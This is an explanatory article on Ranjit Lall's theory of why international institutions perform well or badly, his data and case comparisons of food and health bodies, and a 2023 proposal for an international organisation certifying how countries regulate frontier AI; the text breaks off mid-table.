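# Ranjit Lall on international institutions and the governance of advanced AI

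## Ranjit Lall and his theory of why international institutions succeed or fail

Ranjit Lall is a political scientist at the University of Oxford who studies cooperation between governments. He mainly asks why some of the bodies that governments set up to deal with shared problems, such as hunger and epidemics, work well and others don't. In his book *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), he argues that governments are usually to blame when these bodies perform badly.

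Lall traces his interest in the subject to school holidays in Geneva, where his father, an economist who often worked with United Nations agencies, would come home and say frankly which of them were any good. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then worked as an economist at the Bank of England and wrote editorials for the *Financial Times*. He began the research for the book during his doctorate in government at Harvard, and his dissertation won the Merze Tate Award of the American Political Science Association. He was an assistant professor at the London School of Economics until Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR) hired him as an associate professor from September 2022. He is also a fellow of St John's College, and the university gave him the title of full professor in September 2026 (DPIR 2026). His work on AI consists of three co-authored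 papers. The first, written with eleven others in 2023, proposes an international body to certify how countries regulate the technology. The other two are from 2025.

### Members, staff and a puzzle in Rome

An international institution, as Lall uses the term, is a formal body with members and a permanent staff. A treaty alone does not qualify, because it has no staff who could perform well or badly. The members are mostly states, though he also includes a few partnerships that give companies and charities seats alongside governments. The staff form the secretariat, which runs programmes and prepares the meetings at which the members decide. Delegates of the member states sit on the governing bodies, typically an assembly of all members and a smaller executive board, and approve the budget and general policy. The staff and the delegates therefore run the institution together, but only the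 staff work for it, since the delegates answer to their own governments.

The number of intergovernmental organisations grew from 59 in 1945 to 283 in 2014, and their results differ widely. The World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) are both UN bodies in Rome that work on food security. Nearly every state is a member of both, and each has an executive board whose members serve three-year terms. Yet in Lall's ranking of 54 institutions by the ratings of donor governments, the WFP comes 11th and the FAO 44th. The WFP won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2020, while an independent evaluation of the FAO in 2007 found "a serious state of crisis".

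Lall defines performance as the extent to which public and private stakeholders judge that an institution has made sustained and cost-effective progress toward its objectives. These include the goals in its founding document, those it pursues in practice, and narrower administrative and operational goals. He relies on stakeholders' judgement partly because official goals can be unrealistically ambitious. The FAO's founders, for example, committed it to "humanity's freedom from hunger", which no agency of its size could achieve alone.

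The two leading schools of international relations do little to explain a gap like the one in Rome. Realists regard institutions as tools of powerful states, and neoliberal institutionalists regard them as efficient solutions to problems of cooperation. Both views imply that institutions should all perform about equally well.

### Why states do more damage than staff

Scholars who do study failure have mostly blamed the staff, in explanations Lall calls rogue agency. Vaubel and Dreher, working from economics, argue that officials can pursue bigger budgets and more influence at the expense of the mandate because they know more about their own work than governments can easily find out. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on culture, arguing that a bureaucracy with enough freedom starts to treat its own rules as ends in themselves. On both accounts, more independence should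 mean worse performance. Lall objects that if officials with freedom routinely go astray, it is hard to explain why some institutions do well and why governments keep delegating work to them.

Lall's first premise is that states are more likely than staff to behave opportunistically in ways that damage performance. Even officials who only want a larger budget need donors to believe that the institution works. Officials who want influence need a reputation for competence, because international bodies rely mostly on persuasion and can rarely force compliance. Surveys and ethnographic studies also suggest that many officials care about the mission, perhaps because the jobs attract people who do.

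Before an institution exists, states gain by looking for common interests and building something to serve them. Once it is running, each state may gain more by steering the institution toward its own ends, which Lall calls capture. He calls this shift the Jekyll and Hyde problem. Economists would call it time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looked best beforehand stops looking best once it is under way.

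Governments start to act selfishly only after the founding for several reasons. Few countries would join an institution openly designed to serve one member, and a great power that had to force others to join might as well act alone. A working institution, however, has things worth taking, including a pool of other countries' money and the legitimacy of acting on behalf of the world. Its effects on particular countries also become clear only once it is operating, and governments that see they are losing out start to push back.

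Lall puts this shift into a small formal model in an appendix. An institution can produce collective goods, which benefit all members, and particularistic goods, which benefit one. Write *v* for the amount of particularistic goods that a state would give up for one more unit of the collective good, and *c* for the amount that the extra unit really costs. Before the founding, states choose with everybody's welfare in view, and they keep adding collective goods until

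*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ = *c*

that is, until the values that all *n* members place on one more unit add up to exactly its cost. This is the Samuelson condition for the efficient supply of a public good. After the founding each state counts only its own benefit, and stops where its own *v* equals *c*.

In a hypothetical example, ten countries share an emergency grain reserve, and one more shipload costs $1 million and is worth $200,000 to each of them. The total benefit is $2 million, so the founders would buy it. But a government that considers only its own return would get $200,000 of benefit for $1 million, and would rather spend the money on something for itself. As a result, the institution supplies too little of what it was created to provide and too much of other things.

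The algebra is that of the ordinary free-rider problem, and the result follows from it. But Lall assumes that states maximise joint welfare in one period and their own in the next, so the case for believing that real governments behave this way rests on the argument about temptation.

Lall's theory requires only that staff, on average, support the policies that make for good performance more than states do. This is his reply to sceptics who object that officials can be selfish too, and that looking effective to donors is easier than being effective. He grants that staff have mixed motives and that some may favour their home countries. It does not help much if most governments behave well, because one powerful state with something to gain can trade favours with the others.

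Capture is also hard to define. Governments sometimes change an institution's course for good reasons, and Lall does not want to count that as capture. He says the two can usually be told apart because honest changes are rare and many states coordinate on them. This test is rough, since a single government that pressed an agency to close a failing programme would appear to have captured it.

### What autonomy consists of

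Lall's second premise is that policy autonomy protects an institution's performance, because states are the main threat to it. He defines policy autonomy as the ability of staff to decide, without interference from states, which problems within the mandate the institution works on and what it does about them. Policy autonomy has three dimensions, and on each an institution can have autonomy *de jure*, under its written rules, or *de facto*, in practice.

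| Dimension | What gives staff more autonomy | Where to look *de jure* | Where to look *de facto* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Staff propose policies, prepare the budget and draw up the governing body's work programme | Agenda and budget rules | Actual agenda and budget practice |
| Avoiding a state veto | Majority voting instead of unanimity; equal votes instead of weighted ones | Decision rules of the governing bodies | How those bodies really decide |
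| Money from outside governments | Donations from non-state actors; the institution's own earnings, such as fees and interest | Budget and financing rules | Financial statements |

The least obvious dimension is the veto. A governing body that works by consensus gives every member a veto, while weighted voting can give one to a single member, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has enough votes to block major decisions. Funding matters because a government that provides most of the money can cut its contribution or earmark it for projects it likes, and often it only needs to threaten to do so.

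Lall accepts that causation partly runs the other way, with governments giving more freedom to institutions that already perform well. Good results give states more reason not to capture an institution, since a state that wrecks a useful body loses the benefits and some of its own reputation. They also attract outside donors. Bad results have the opposite effects, so institutions tend to drift toward one of two stable conditions, free and effective or captured and ineffective. But he argues that the process normally starts with a change in autonomy. In his view, a lucky improvement in performance would not win staff more freedom unless others saw autonomy as the cause, and interference would probably cut the improvement short anyway. The requirement that others see the cause is a strong one, because a ministry could easily leave a successful agency alone without any view about why it succeeded.

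The other worry is that staff who are independent of governments may be accountable to no one. Lall replies that institutions can answer to audiences other than states. Independent evaluation offices, rules on public access to documents and complaints procedures all expose poor work without giving any government control of policy, and he argues that they improve performance in their own right.

### Why a good charter is not enough

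The obvious remedy is to write independence into the founding rules. Governments do this at home with central banks. They know they will want to loosen monetary policy before an election, so they leave the decision to a central bank whose independence is protected by law. Many scholars of institutional design apply the same idea to international institutions and assume that states mostly respect the formal barriers they have built.

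Lall's third premise is that formal rules cannot guarantee autonomy, above all against powerful states. Courts and a legislature can protect a central bank's independence, but no authority above an international institution punishes a government that ignores the rules on who sets the agenda. Other members could punish it together, but each would rather leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Campaign groups seldom see such breaches and have other priorities. Powerful states are therefore the most likely enforcers, but they often have the most to gain from breaking the rules. Founders also cannot foresee which future policies will hurt them, so they misjudge how much freedom to grant. Ignoring the charter is then easier than amending it, which usually takes the consent of a large majority.

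The political scientist Randall Stone explains the same behaviour less pessimistically. He argues that powerful states follow the formal rules in ordinary times, and that weaker states tolerate informal interference when a powerful state has a lot at stake. Rule-breaking is then part of a bargain, so it should be limited and weaker states should expect it. Lall replies that it is far more frequent than such a bargain would allow, and that weaker states contest it.

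Lall still gives design some role. He accepts that rules can bind when they enforce themselves or have strong enforcement machinery behind them, as some dispute settlement systems do. He also concedes that the tasks founders assign to an institution are a kind of design, and tasks matter a great deal in his theory. Although he warns that reforming formal governance is unlikely to work, he suggests that staff lobby to replace consensus with majority voting, which makes sense only if written rules offer some protection.

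### Alliances and stealth

Lall's fourth premise is that real autonomy grows out of an institution's daily work in two ways, which he calls alliances and stealth.

An operational alliance is a sustained collaboration in which an international institution and actors above or below the state exercise authority together. The partner may be an NGO that delivers emergency aid, an industry association that helps write a code of conduct, or another international body. Such partners have a stake in the institution's success, and they can deter governments from interfering by lobbying politicians at home, publicising the damage or rallying other governments. They also bring expertise, which helps the institution's staff set the agenda, and sometimes money.

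Lall expects more protection where alliances are numerous, deep and broad. An alliance is deep when partners do real work at some stage of policy, from setting the agenda to enforcement, rather than just issuing a joint press release. Breadth matters because partners have different strengths. Campaign groups are good at applying pressure, research bodies at supplying technical knowledge, and companies and foundations at providing funding.

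Stealth is possible when tasks are difficult for states to monitor, either because the work is hard to observe or because judging it takes special knowledge. Lall sorts six common tasks by how difficult they are to monitor.

| Task | Example | Cost to states of monitoring the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating agreements | The World Trade Organization hosts trade negotiations | Low |
| Monitoring compliance | The International Labour Organization collects governments' reports on its conventions | Low |
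| Capacity building | The UN Industrial Development Organization passes skills and equipment to developing countries | Low |
| Designing interventions | The IMF attaches policy conditions to its lending | High |
| Allocating resources | The World Bank lends for development projects | High |
| Implementing operations | UNICEF delivers aid to children in the field | High |

Although the staff monitor the states in the second row, the right-hand column describes how easily states can monitor the staff. This is easy because the information usually comes from governments. For the last three tasks, delegates who want to block a proposal or write their own must first learn things that only the staff know. In an earlier statement of the theory, the 2017 article *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall called this second source of autonomy technical complexity. Monitoring cost is a broader idea, since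 a food convoy in a remote district is hard to monitor but not technically complex.

Critics can fairly object that the rogue-agency school warns about stealth. Lall agrees with that school that hidden information weakens governments' control, and disagrees only about whether this is bad. He relies on his first premise, that states are the more dangerous party, to conclude that withholding information from them does more good than harm. The argument for stealth has no other support, so anyone who doubts the Jekyll and Hyde problem should doubt this argument too.

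Alliances raise a different difficulty, because an institution that relies on outsiders to resist states may come under the outsiders' control instead. Much research on American government treats ties with interest groups as a limit on what agencies can do. Lall answers that operational partners share the institution's aims and gain from its success. He argues that such ties widen its freedom when politicians are prone to meddle and formal protections are weak, as they commonly are internationally. This is plausible when the partner is a charity delivering food, but less so when it is a company whose products the institution buys. Lall's definition of policy autonomy would not capture that company's influence, because it counts only interference by states.

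### A donor tries to divert the grain

Suppose a powerful donor wants an emergency food programme to send grain to a friendly government, although a country allied with the donor's rival is hungrier. In one version, the staff do little more than support a committee of governments that allocates the aid. The donor's delegates have the same figures as everyone else. They propose the change and hold up the budget until they get it. The charter allows a majority vote, but nobody wants to call one against the largest contributor. No outside group knows enough to complain, so the grain goes to the friendly government.

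In the other version, the staff assess needs in the field and design the operation, and charities deliver the food. The delegates cannot easily show that the assessment is wrong or draw up a credible alternative. The charities brief legislators and newspapers in the donor's capital, a foundation offers to cover part of any cut, and other governments hear what is happening. The donor wants the same thing as before and might still get it, but with more difficulty.

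Lall describes rough historical counterparts for both. In 1946 the FAO's first director-general, John Boyd Orr, proposed a World Food Board to stabilize prices and hold an emergency reserve. He had wide formal powers, and the FAO's assembly decided most matters by simple majority. The United States feared for its export prices and for its use of food aid as a political tool, while Britain feared more expensive imports. The two countries kept the plan from a vote by sending it to a commission of governments, which rejected it. The commission also recommended replacing the FAO's executive committee of independent experts with a council of 18 states, which the members did in 1947. Decades later, during the Cold War, the WFP's staff pushed through development projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam against American wishes.

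The WFP case is a little awkward for the theory. Lall notes that in most instances the United States chose not to block consensus because it expected to lose a majority vote. So a written rule giving all members equal votes helped protect the WFP. Governments would also have had little reason to replace the FAO's committee of experts if formal arrangements could never constrain them.

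## How the theory was tested and what reviewers dispute

To test the theory, Lall scores how well 54 institutions performed, and how free their staff were from interference by states, between 2008 and 2018. He presents this work in *Learning from Assessment*, the statistical chapter of his book, and calls the dataset the Performance of International Institutions Project (PIIP). He then compares seven of the 54 in depth to see whether their histories unfolded as the theory predicts.

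### Performance as donors see it

The performance scores come from governments that fund the institutions. After 2000, aid ministries wanted clearer evidence of results, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 increased their concern about value for money. Several began to publish ratings of the institutions they funded. Lall uses the ratings of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and of MOPAN, a network of 18 donor countries that evaluates institutions jointly. The British and Australian evaluators consulted charities, companies and international officials as well as governments, and sought out grassroots groups in poor countries. The Danish, Dutch and Swedish evaluators relied mostly on their own ministries and embassies.

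The six evaluations contain 51 indicators of results, financial management, strategy and the use of information about performance. Within each evaluation, an institution that does well on one indicator tends to do well on the others. Lall therefore combined each evaluation's indicators by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation (56% on average). Each institution gets a score from every donor that rated it, and the average score is zero. The World Bank came top overall and the UN Industrial Development Organization came last.

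These donors are also member states, so they may give low scores to institutions that do not serve them. Lall replies that a biased donor would favour institutions it controls, which would make his theory look worse. But states other than the donors may control an institution with little autonomy. Rich countries fought developing countries for years over the direction of the FAO, for example, and their low ratings of it could partly reflect that quarrel. Lall also argues that the donors largely agree, with an average correlation of 0.49 between their scores. Some of that agreement comes from shared sources, however, because the Danish and Dutch evaluators drew on MOPAN's surveys and the British evaluation.

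Donors chose which institutions to rate mainly by how much money they had given them. The resulting sample of 54 consists of 45 intergovernmental organisations, seven public–private partnerships and two non-governmental bodies, the Red Cross committee and federation. Nineteen work on economic development, twelve on health, nine on humanitarian aid, eight on the environment and four on education. The sample includes the World Trade Organization and the IMF, but not the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Lall warns against applying the results to small or specialised institutions.

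### Autonomy on paper and in practice

Lall scores autonomy from 0 to 6 by adding up the three dimensions in his definition:

autonomy = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + (*v* × *e*) + *d* + *i*

Each *a* is 1 if the staff do a particular job and 0 if they do not. The jobs are proposing policies, drafting the budget and preparing the governing body's agenda. The value of *v* is 1 if members decide by simple majority, 0.5 if they need a larger majority and 0 if they need unanimity. The value of *e* is 1 if members have equal votes and 0 otherwise. The share of donations that comes from non-state sources is *d*, and the share of income that the institution earns itself is *i*.

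Lall measured autonomy in practice by taking *d* and *i* from the institutions' accounts and the other features from a survey of senior officials, mostly in the office of the chief of staff. He ran the survey between 2013 and 2019 and got answers from all 54 institutions. He measured autonomy on paper by looking for the same features in charters and regulations, scoring *d* and *i* by whether the rules allow such income.

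The two scores are almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Written rules give staff the job of preparing the agenda in 55% of cases, but staff do it in 90%. Almost half of the institutions have a governing body that may decide by majority vote but works by consensus in practice.

The survey has an obvious weakness, since officials are judging their own freedom. Lall's definition of a non-state source is also generous, because it includes the European Commission and other UN bodies. By his count, the WFP has received nearly $12 billion from non-state sources since 2000. The Commission gave $6.5 billion of this, much of it from European governments, and private donors gave $1.1 billion.

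### What goes with good performance

Institutions whose staff have more autonomy in practice tend to get better ratings. The correlation is positive for all six sets of ratings and averages 0.54, compared with −0.04 for autonomy on paper. Lall then used regression to control for the number of members, how much they disagree on foreign policy and how many policy areas the institution covers. The model predicts that a rise of one standard deviation in autonomy in practice, or about one point on the scale, would move a middling institution up to the 74th percentile of performance. The same increase in autonomy on paper would move it only to the 52nd.

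The result is less uniform across the 51 separate indicators. Autonomy in practice has a positive coefficient for 48, but a statistically significant one for only 26. The model also leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in average ratings unexplained. In a generally admiring 2024 review of Lall's book, Yves Steinebach of the University of Oslo points out that institutions with similar autonomy can perform very differently. He asks why some staffs make good use of their freedom and others do not.

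Lall also tested where autonomy in practice comes from. He counted the partners on each institution's website and calculated

alliances = log(number + 1) × depth × breadth

Depth is the share of alliances that involve real work, and breadth is the share of the five kinds of partner that the institution has. For example, an institution with 50 partners from three of the five kinds, 80% of them doing real work, would score about 1.9, close to the average of 1.8. Here is how alliances and tasks relate to autonomy in Lall's regressions.

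| Characteristic of the institution | Difference in autonomy in practice (0–6 scale) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances one standard deviation higher | +0.49 | Yes |
| Designs interventions | +1.23 | Yes |
| Implements operations | +1.12 | Yes |
| Allocates resources | +0.51 | Yes |
| Builds capacity | −0.18 | No |
| Monitors compliance | −0.37 | No |
| Facilitates agreements | −1.09 | Yes |

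This fits the argument about stealth, because states find the tasks with positive coefficients hard to monitor. But the tasks overlap a great deal. The institutions that design interventions are mostly the same as those that implement operations, so it is hard to tell from the data which task matters more. Formal autonomy again makes little difference, and its coefficient is slightly negative in every model.

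### Which way the causation runs

Lall used two-stage least squares to separate the effect of autonomy on performance from the effect of performance on autonomy. He first predicted each institution's autonomy from characteristics that good performance should not affect, such as its tasks, alliances and age. He then checked whether performance rises with this predicted autonomy, which leaves out any freedom an institution gained as a reward for good results. He did the same in reverse to estimate the effect of performance on autonomy.

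The effect of autonomy on performance was larger than before. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy now takes a middling institution to the 86th percentile for performance. Performance also seems to affect autonomy, though less consistently, with a positive coefficient in 19 of 21 models and a significant one in eight. Lall concludes that autonomy affects performance more strongly than the reverse. That effect is more consistent, but his figures do not show that it is larger. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in performance raises autonomy by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 for the effect of autonomy on performance.

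More seriously, the method works only if tasks and alliances affect performance solely through autonomy. A charity that delivers food well improves the World Food Programme's results even if no government tries to interfere. Lall partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis without alliances. Tasks are harder to deal with, because donors can see the results of a vaccination campaign more easily than those of a negotiating forum. His additional controls include policy area, income and membership of the UN system, but not tasks. Some of the apparent benefit of autonomy may therefore come from doing work with visible results.

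The data also cannot show what happens when an institution gains or loses freedom, because very little changed within any of them over the decade. The 293 yearly observations in effect compare 54 institutions with one another. Lall says that neither statistical analysis can fully establish the causes, so he turns to history.

### Two comparisons

Lall chose institutions that resemble each other in most ways but differ in autonomy and performance. The first comparison covers three UN bodies in Rome with nearly the same members: the FAO, the WFP, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), which finances farming projects in poor countries. The second covers four health bodies in Geneva: the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's joint AIDS programme (UNAIDS), the vaccine funder Gavi, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

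| Institution | Autonomy on paper | Autonomy in practice | Alliances | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | 5.00 | 1.22 | 1.05 | −0.84 |
| WFP | 5.67 | 3.53 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| IFAD | 4.50 | 3.82 | 2.75 | 0.40 |
| WHO | 4.00 | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.49 |
| UNAIDS | 4.50 | 1.10 | 1.39 | −0.57 |
| Gavi | 2.00 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Global Fund | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.52 | 0.83 |

### Food: the FAO, the WFP and IFAD

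In 1949, soon after governments rejected the World Food Board, the FAO's staff proposed a more modest scheme: a clearing house that would buy surplus food for dollars and sell it cheaply to hungry countries for their own currencies. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and France blocked it, and the members instead set up a committee of governments to collect information about surpluses.

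Developing countries had a large majority in the FAO by the 1970s, and they steered it toward technical assistance for themselves. Rich countries responded by freezing the budget, paying late and funding projects they chose themselves. A South American delegate told Lall that his group wanted to redistribute benefits even if this caused waste and discord, since rich countries had already ruined any chance of an effective FAO. This supports Lall's claim that poor performance invites more capture. It also shows that weaker states can capture an institution when there are enough of them.

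The WFP, by contrast, gained autonomy. In the 1980s it was still almost a department of the FAO, which vetted its policy papers and interfered in its hiring, and the quarrels between rich and poor countries spread to it through the FAO. Its executive director, James Ingram, appealed to the UN, the programme's other parent body. UN lawyers and inspectors agreed that the FAO had exceeded its authority, and Ingram stopped sending the FAO documents for advance approval. In 1991 the member states gave the WFP control of its own administration and finances.

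Lall rightly presents this as a story about allies, but the ally relied mainly on a legal opinion about the written rules, and the victory consisted of better rules. Ingram could hardly have won this way if formal rules mattered as little as the statistics suggest.

There is also evidence that the WFP used its freedom to pursue its mandate. Christopher Barrett and Kevin Heisey, whose work Lall cites, studied food aid to 114 countries from 1975 to 1998. The WFP sent more where food was scarce, while the United States' own food aid barely responded to scarcity. Lall's comparison of overheads is less convincing. The WFP spent about 6% of its money on administration between 1975 and 1990, compared with about a fifth at the FAO, but an agency that buys and ships food in bulk will naturally spend a smaller share on administration.

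IFAD provides something close to an experiment. Rich countries led by the United States had barred it from supervising the projects it funded, so other agencies supervised them. The staff argued for years that this harmed results, and in 1997 the members let them supervise 15 projects as a trial. IFAD's evaluation office reported in 2005 that these projects did better on nearly every indicator of implementation. The members amended the treaty the next year, and by 2009 IFAD was supervising three-quarters of its projects. The evaluators belonged to IFAD, though they worked independently of its management. The trial tested only project supervision, which is a narrow part of what Lall means by autonomy.

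Steinebach mainly criticises Lall for saying little about the staff, who build the alliances. Other research finds that bureaucracies differ in ambition and in how readily they involve outsiders. The FAO's history supports Steinebach. Lall reports that from the 1970s the FAO repeatedly turned down chances to work with others because it feared competition and a loss of authority. It ended up with few useful partners, and more than 60% of those it listed in the years Lall studied were partners in name only. The independent evaluation of 2007 found that 93% of surveyed staff strongly supported the FAO's goals, so they were probably not indifferent to the mission. But an agency that refuses partners to protect its authority is behaving as the rogue-agency school would expect, and these refusals helped leave the FAO exposed to governments.

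The evaluation led to reforms that halted the fall in the FAO's income, though a senior manager told Lall that member states still dominated policy. In a review essay on the book, Edward Mansfield asks why stakeholders so often keep supporting institutions that perform poorly, and how such institutions can recover. Lall partly addresses the first question in a 2021 article, *The Financial Consequences of Rating International Institutions*. Using data on 53 institutions, he argues that ratings affect funding more when institutions face stronger competition for money and have deeper alliances. A poorly rated institution with few rivals may therefore keep its funding.

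### Health: the WHO, UNAIDS, Gavi and the Global Fund

The health comparison is a harder test, because the WHO and UNAIDS have more autonomy on paper than Gavi and the Global Fund but less in practice, and they perform worse. All four work worldwide from Geneva and have boards of 28 to 38 members. However, the WHO and UNAIDS have only states as members, while Gavi and the Global Fund also include charities, companies and research institutes.

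The WHO's founders wanted its executive board to consist of health experts serving in a personal capacity. In 1950 industrialised countries tried to replace them with government representatives, and the first director-general, Brock Chisholm, defeated the plan by threatening to resign. But he left in 1953, and under his successor the experts increasingly acted for their governments, without any change to the constitution.

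In 1985 the United States, whose contribution made up a quarter of the WHO's regular budget, refused to pay in full because the WHO had published a list of essential medicines that the US government said harmed American drug companies. It then threatened further cuts to obtain procedures that in effect required consensus on the budget. Large donors also moved their money into voluntary contributions for purposes they chose, and by the early 1990s these exceeded the regular payments.

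Smallpox was the great exception. The WHO's staff eradicated it in a campaign that ran from 1967 to 1980. They had unusual freedom, helped by better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union and by partnerships with local leaders and vaccinators. Member states had rejected an earlier proposal in the 1950s, which delayed the campaign by more than 15 years. This contrast is good evidence for the theory because it involves the same institution at different times. The smallpox case fits less well with Lall's claim that American pressure for narrow medical campaigns explains the WHO's failures against malaria and tuberculosis, because smallpox eradication was a narrow medical campaign too. Some diseases are also easier to eradicate than others.

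Lall attributes the freedom of Gavi and the Global Fund to their many partners and to their role in choosing which health programmes to finance, which takes expertise that most government delegates lack. UNAIDS has weaker alliances, and states can easily observe its main work, which is coordinating other agencies and building capacity. But the founders of Gavi and the Global Fund also gave them non-state members, and Lall's score for formal autonomy leaves out membership. The score may therefore miss the design feature that most protects them, and comparing them with UNAIDS may understate how useful formal design is.

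In both comparisons, the successful institutions also do different work from the others. They deliver food or finance projects, while the FAO, the WHO and UNAIDS spend much of their time helping governments agree. The histories show that states interfered and that allies helped, but not how the FAO would have performed if it had kept its freedom and done the same work.

### Accountability to people other than governments

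If governments should not interfere, there has to be another way to detect poor performance by staff. Lall relies on evaluations, open records and complaints procedures, which he calls second-wave accountability. Mansfield raises a related worry that even institutions that perform well can have harmful side effects, which ratings of how well an institution meets its own objectives could easily miss.

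In *Making Global Governance Accountable*, Lall asks why some institutions adopt such arrangements and others do not. He finds that adoption is more likely where many international NGOs work on the same issue, and that the link is stronger when the institution's tasks are hard for states to monitor. The NGOs work largely by pressing member states, especially powerful ones, so governments still matter a great deal to accountability. An institution in a field with few NGOs may escape scrutiny from both NGOs and governments.

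In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2022) tested whether openness improves results by studying about 20,000 projects in 183 countries, financed by 12 aid agencies. Projects had better outcomes after an agency adopted a policy giving the public access to information, but only if people could appeal to an independent body when staff refused a request. The benefit was larger where outsiders could organise more easily and where other oversight of projects was weak. These findings are associations, so the better outcomes may reflect other improvements at the agencies that introduced independent appeals.

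They argue that access policies often fail because officials refuse requests that could expose poor performance, which fits poorly with the more flattering view of international staff. They also find signs that project staff change their behaviour when they expect an appeal. Lall's theory can accommodate this, since it requires only that staff do less damage than states. But their explanation implies that staff can use the secrecy that protects good work from governments to hide bad work from everyone else.

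## The 2023 proposal to certify how countries regulate AI

Lall wrote his first paper on AI with eleven other people. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new institution, the International AI Organization (IAIO), that would check whether each country regulates AI to an agreed minimum standard. Countries that met the standard could trade freely with one another in AI products and the chips that run them, while other countries would lose much of that trade.

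Robert Trager of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government led the group, whose members worked at universities, research institutes and Microsoft. The plan draws more on the regulation of aviation, shipping and banking than on Lall's book, which the group cites in a footnote on the value of an independent secretariat.

### Why civilian AI, and why countries instead of companies

The authors are mainly concerned with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. An AI model is a computer file that thieves can copy exactly, and people in one country can use it to cause harm in another. Governments may also weaken their rules to give their own companies an advantage. Countries disagree about issues like privacy, but the authors think they share enough interest in public safety to agree on minimum standards for it.

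The plan covers all AI except what states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. It starts with civilian AI because companies lead the field. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Governments were also already discussing civilian rules, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Experience with civilian rules could help with military ones later. But the exemption leaves an obvious loophole, because a government could put a project under military authority to keep it away from the IAIO.

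The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies, mainly to protect commercial and national secrets. A thorough safety test can require access to a model's internal workings, and a government with leading AI companies is unlikely to give foreign officials that access. Each country's own regulator would therefore do the testing, and the IAIO would examine the regulator. Governments could also choose how to meet the standards and would keep the power to punish companies.

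### From standards to market access

The IAIO would first write standards with national regulators, companies and outside experts. The authors sketch one version, in which every certified country must issue three kinds of licence.

| Who or what needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations | The developer describes the training, data and hardware in advance, the developer or a third party assesses the risks, and the regulator controls access after release |
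| An AI firm | Trains models with more than a set amount of computing (no figure given) | The firm shows that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past |
| A data centre or its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | The operator turns away unlicensed firms and projects, accounts for its chips, protects models from theft and reports customers who train frontier models |

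An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, and the number of operations is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. The two example thresholds fit together fairly well. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for the best chips of 2023, then 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷, and

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A data centre at the size limit could therefore train a model at the computing limit in about a month. A developer might try to avoid the rules by splitting the work between several small centres, which is one reason the authors want operators to report on their customers.

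After a country passes its laws, the IAIO would audit it to check that the laws match the standards and that the regulator can reliably enforce them. A small country could avoid the cost of building a technical agency by asking the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, but its own government would still have to impose any penalties.

The IAIO could not punish a country that failed certification. Other countries would enforce the system by banning imports of products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, since governments restrict those exports for other reasons too.

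In the strongest version of the plan, a country must write these trade limits into its own law to be certified. This is meant to solve a problem that Lall's book also describes, in which each government leaves it to the others to punish a violator. A government that kept trading with the violator would put its own certificate at risk, and governments that wanted to let the violator off would have to act together to change the rules. The authors say that this reverses the free-rider problem "to some extent". Somebody at the IAIO must still be willing to withdraw the certificate of a large economy that does not enforce the rules.

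Here is how the strong version might work for an invented country, Norvia, which has one big AI company:

1. Norvia passes a licensing law and hires inspectors, and the IAIO helps to train them. The auditors are satisfied and certify the country. Norvia's company sells medical software abroad and buys foreign chips.
2. Three years later the company is falling behind its rivals. Norvia's government tells the regulator to approve new models quickly, and inspectors stop reading the risk assessments. The law has not changed, but the next audit finds that nobody is applying it.
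3. The IAIO withdraws the certificate. Other members' laws now block the medical software and stop the chip shipments. A neighbour would like to keep buying, but it would endanger its own certificate.
4. The company, which wanted lighter rules, now lobbies for proper inspections so that it can export again.

The plan depends on step 4, and so on Norvia needing foreign markets more than those markets need Norvia.

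### Models from aviation, shipping and banking

The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee aviation. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a "significant safety concern" means that a state's oversight is inadequate, not necessarily that its airlines are unsafe. ICAO cannot ground airlines, but countries can refuse to let foreign ones in.

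The United States does this through its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which began assessing other countries' aviation authorities in 1992. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that the FAA judged that 79 countries met ICAO standards at the time and 22 did not. When the FAA downgrades a country whose airlines already fly to the United States, it freezes changes to those airlines' operations and monitors them more closely. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains that American airlines must also stop selling seats on those carriers' flights under shared codes.

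This precedent differs from the plan in that the FAA bases its ratings on its own inspectors' work, as its *IASA Results Definitions* explains. The best-documented penalty in aviation therefore comes from one country with a very large market acting on its own assessment, whereas the IAIO's members would act on an international body's decision. Trager and colleagues would also let countries run their own checks.

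The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks results as well as laws. It judges countries on 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering and publishes lists of those with weak systems.

The authors compare the IAIO with three other models that people have suggested for AI.

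| Model | What it would do | How the IAIO differs |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect AI projects directly and refer violations to the UN Security Council | National regulators inspect companies, and other countries' trade laws supply the penalty |
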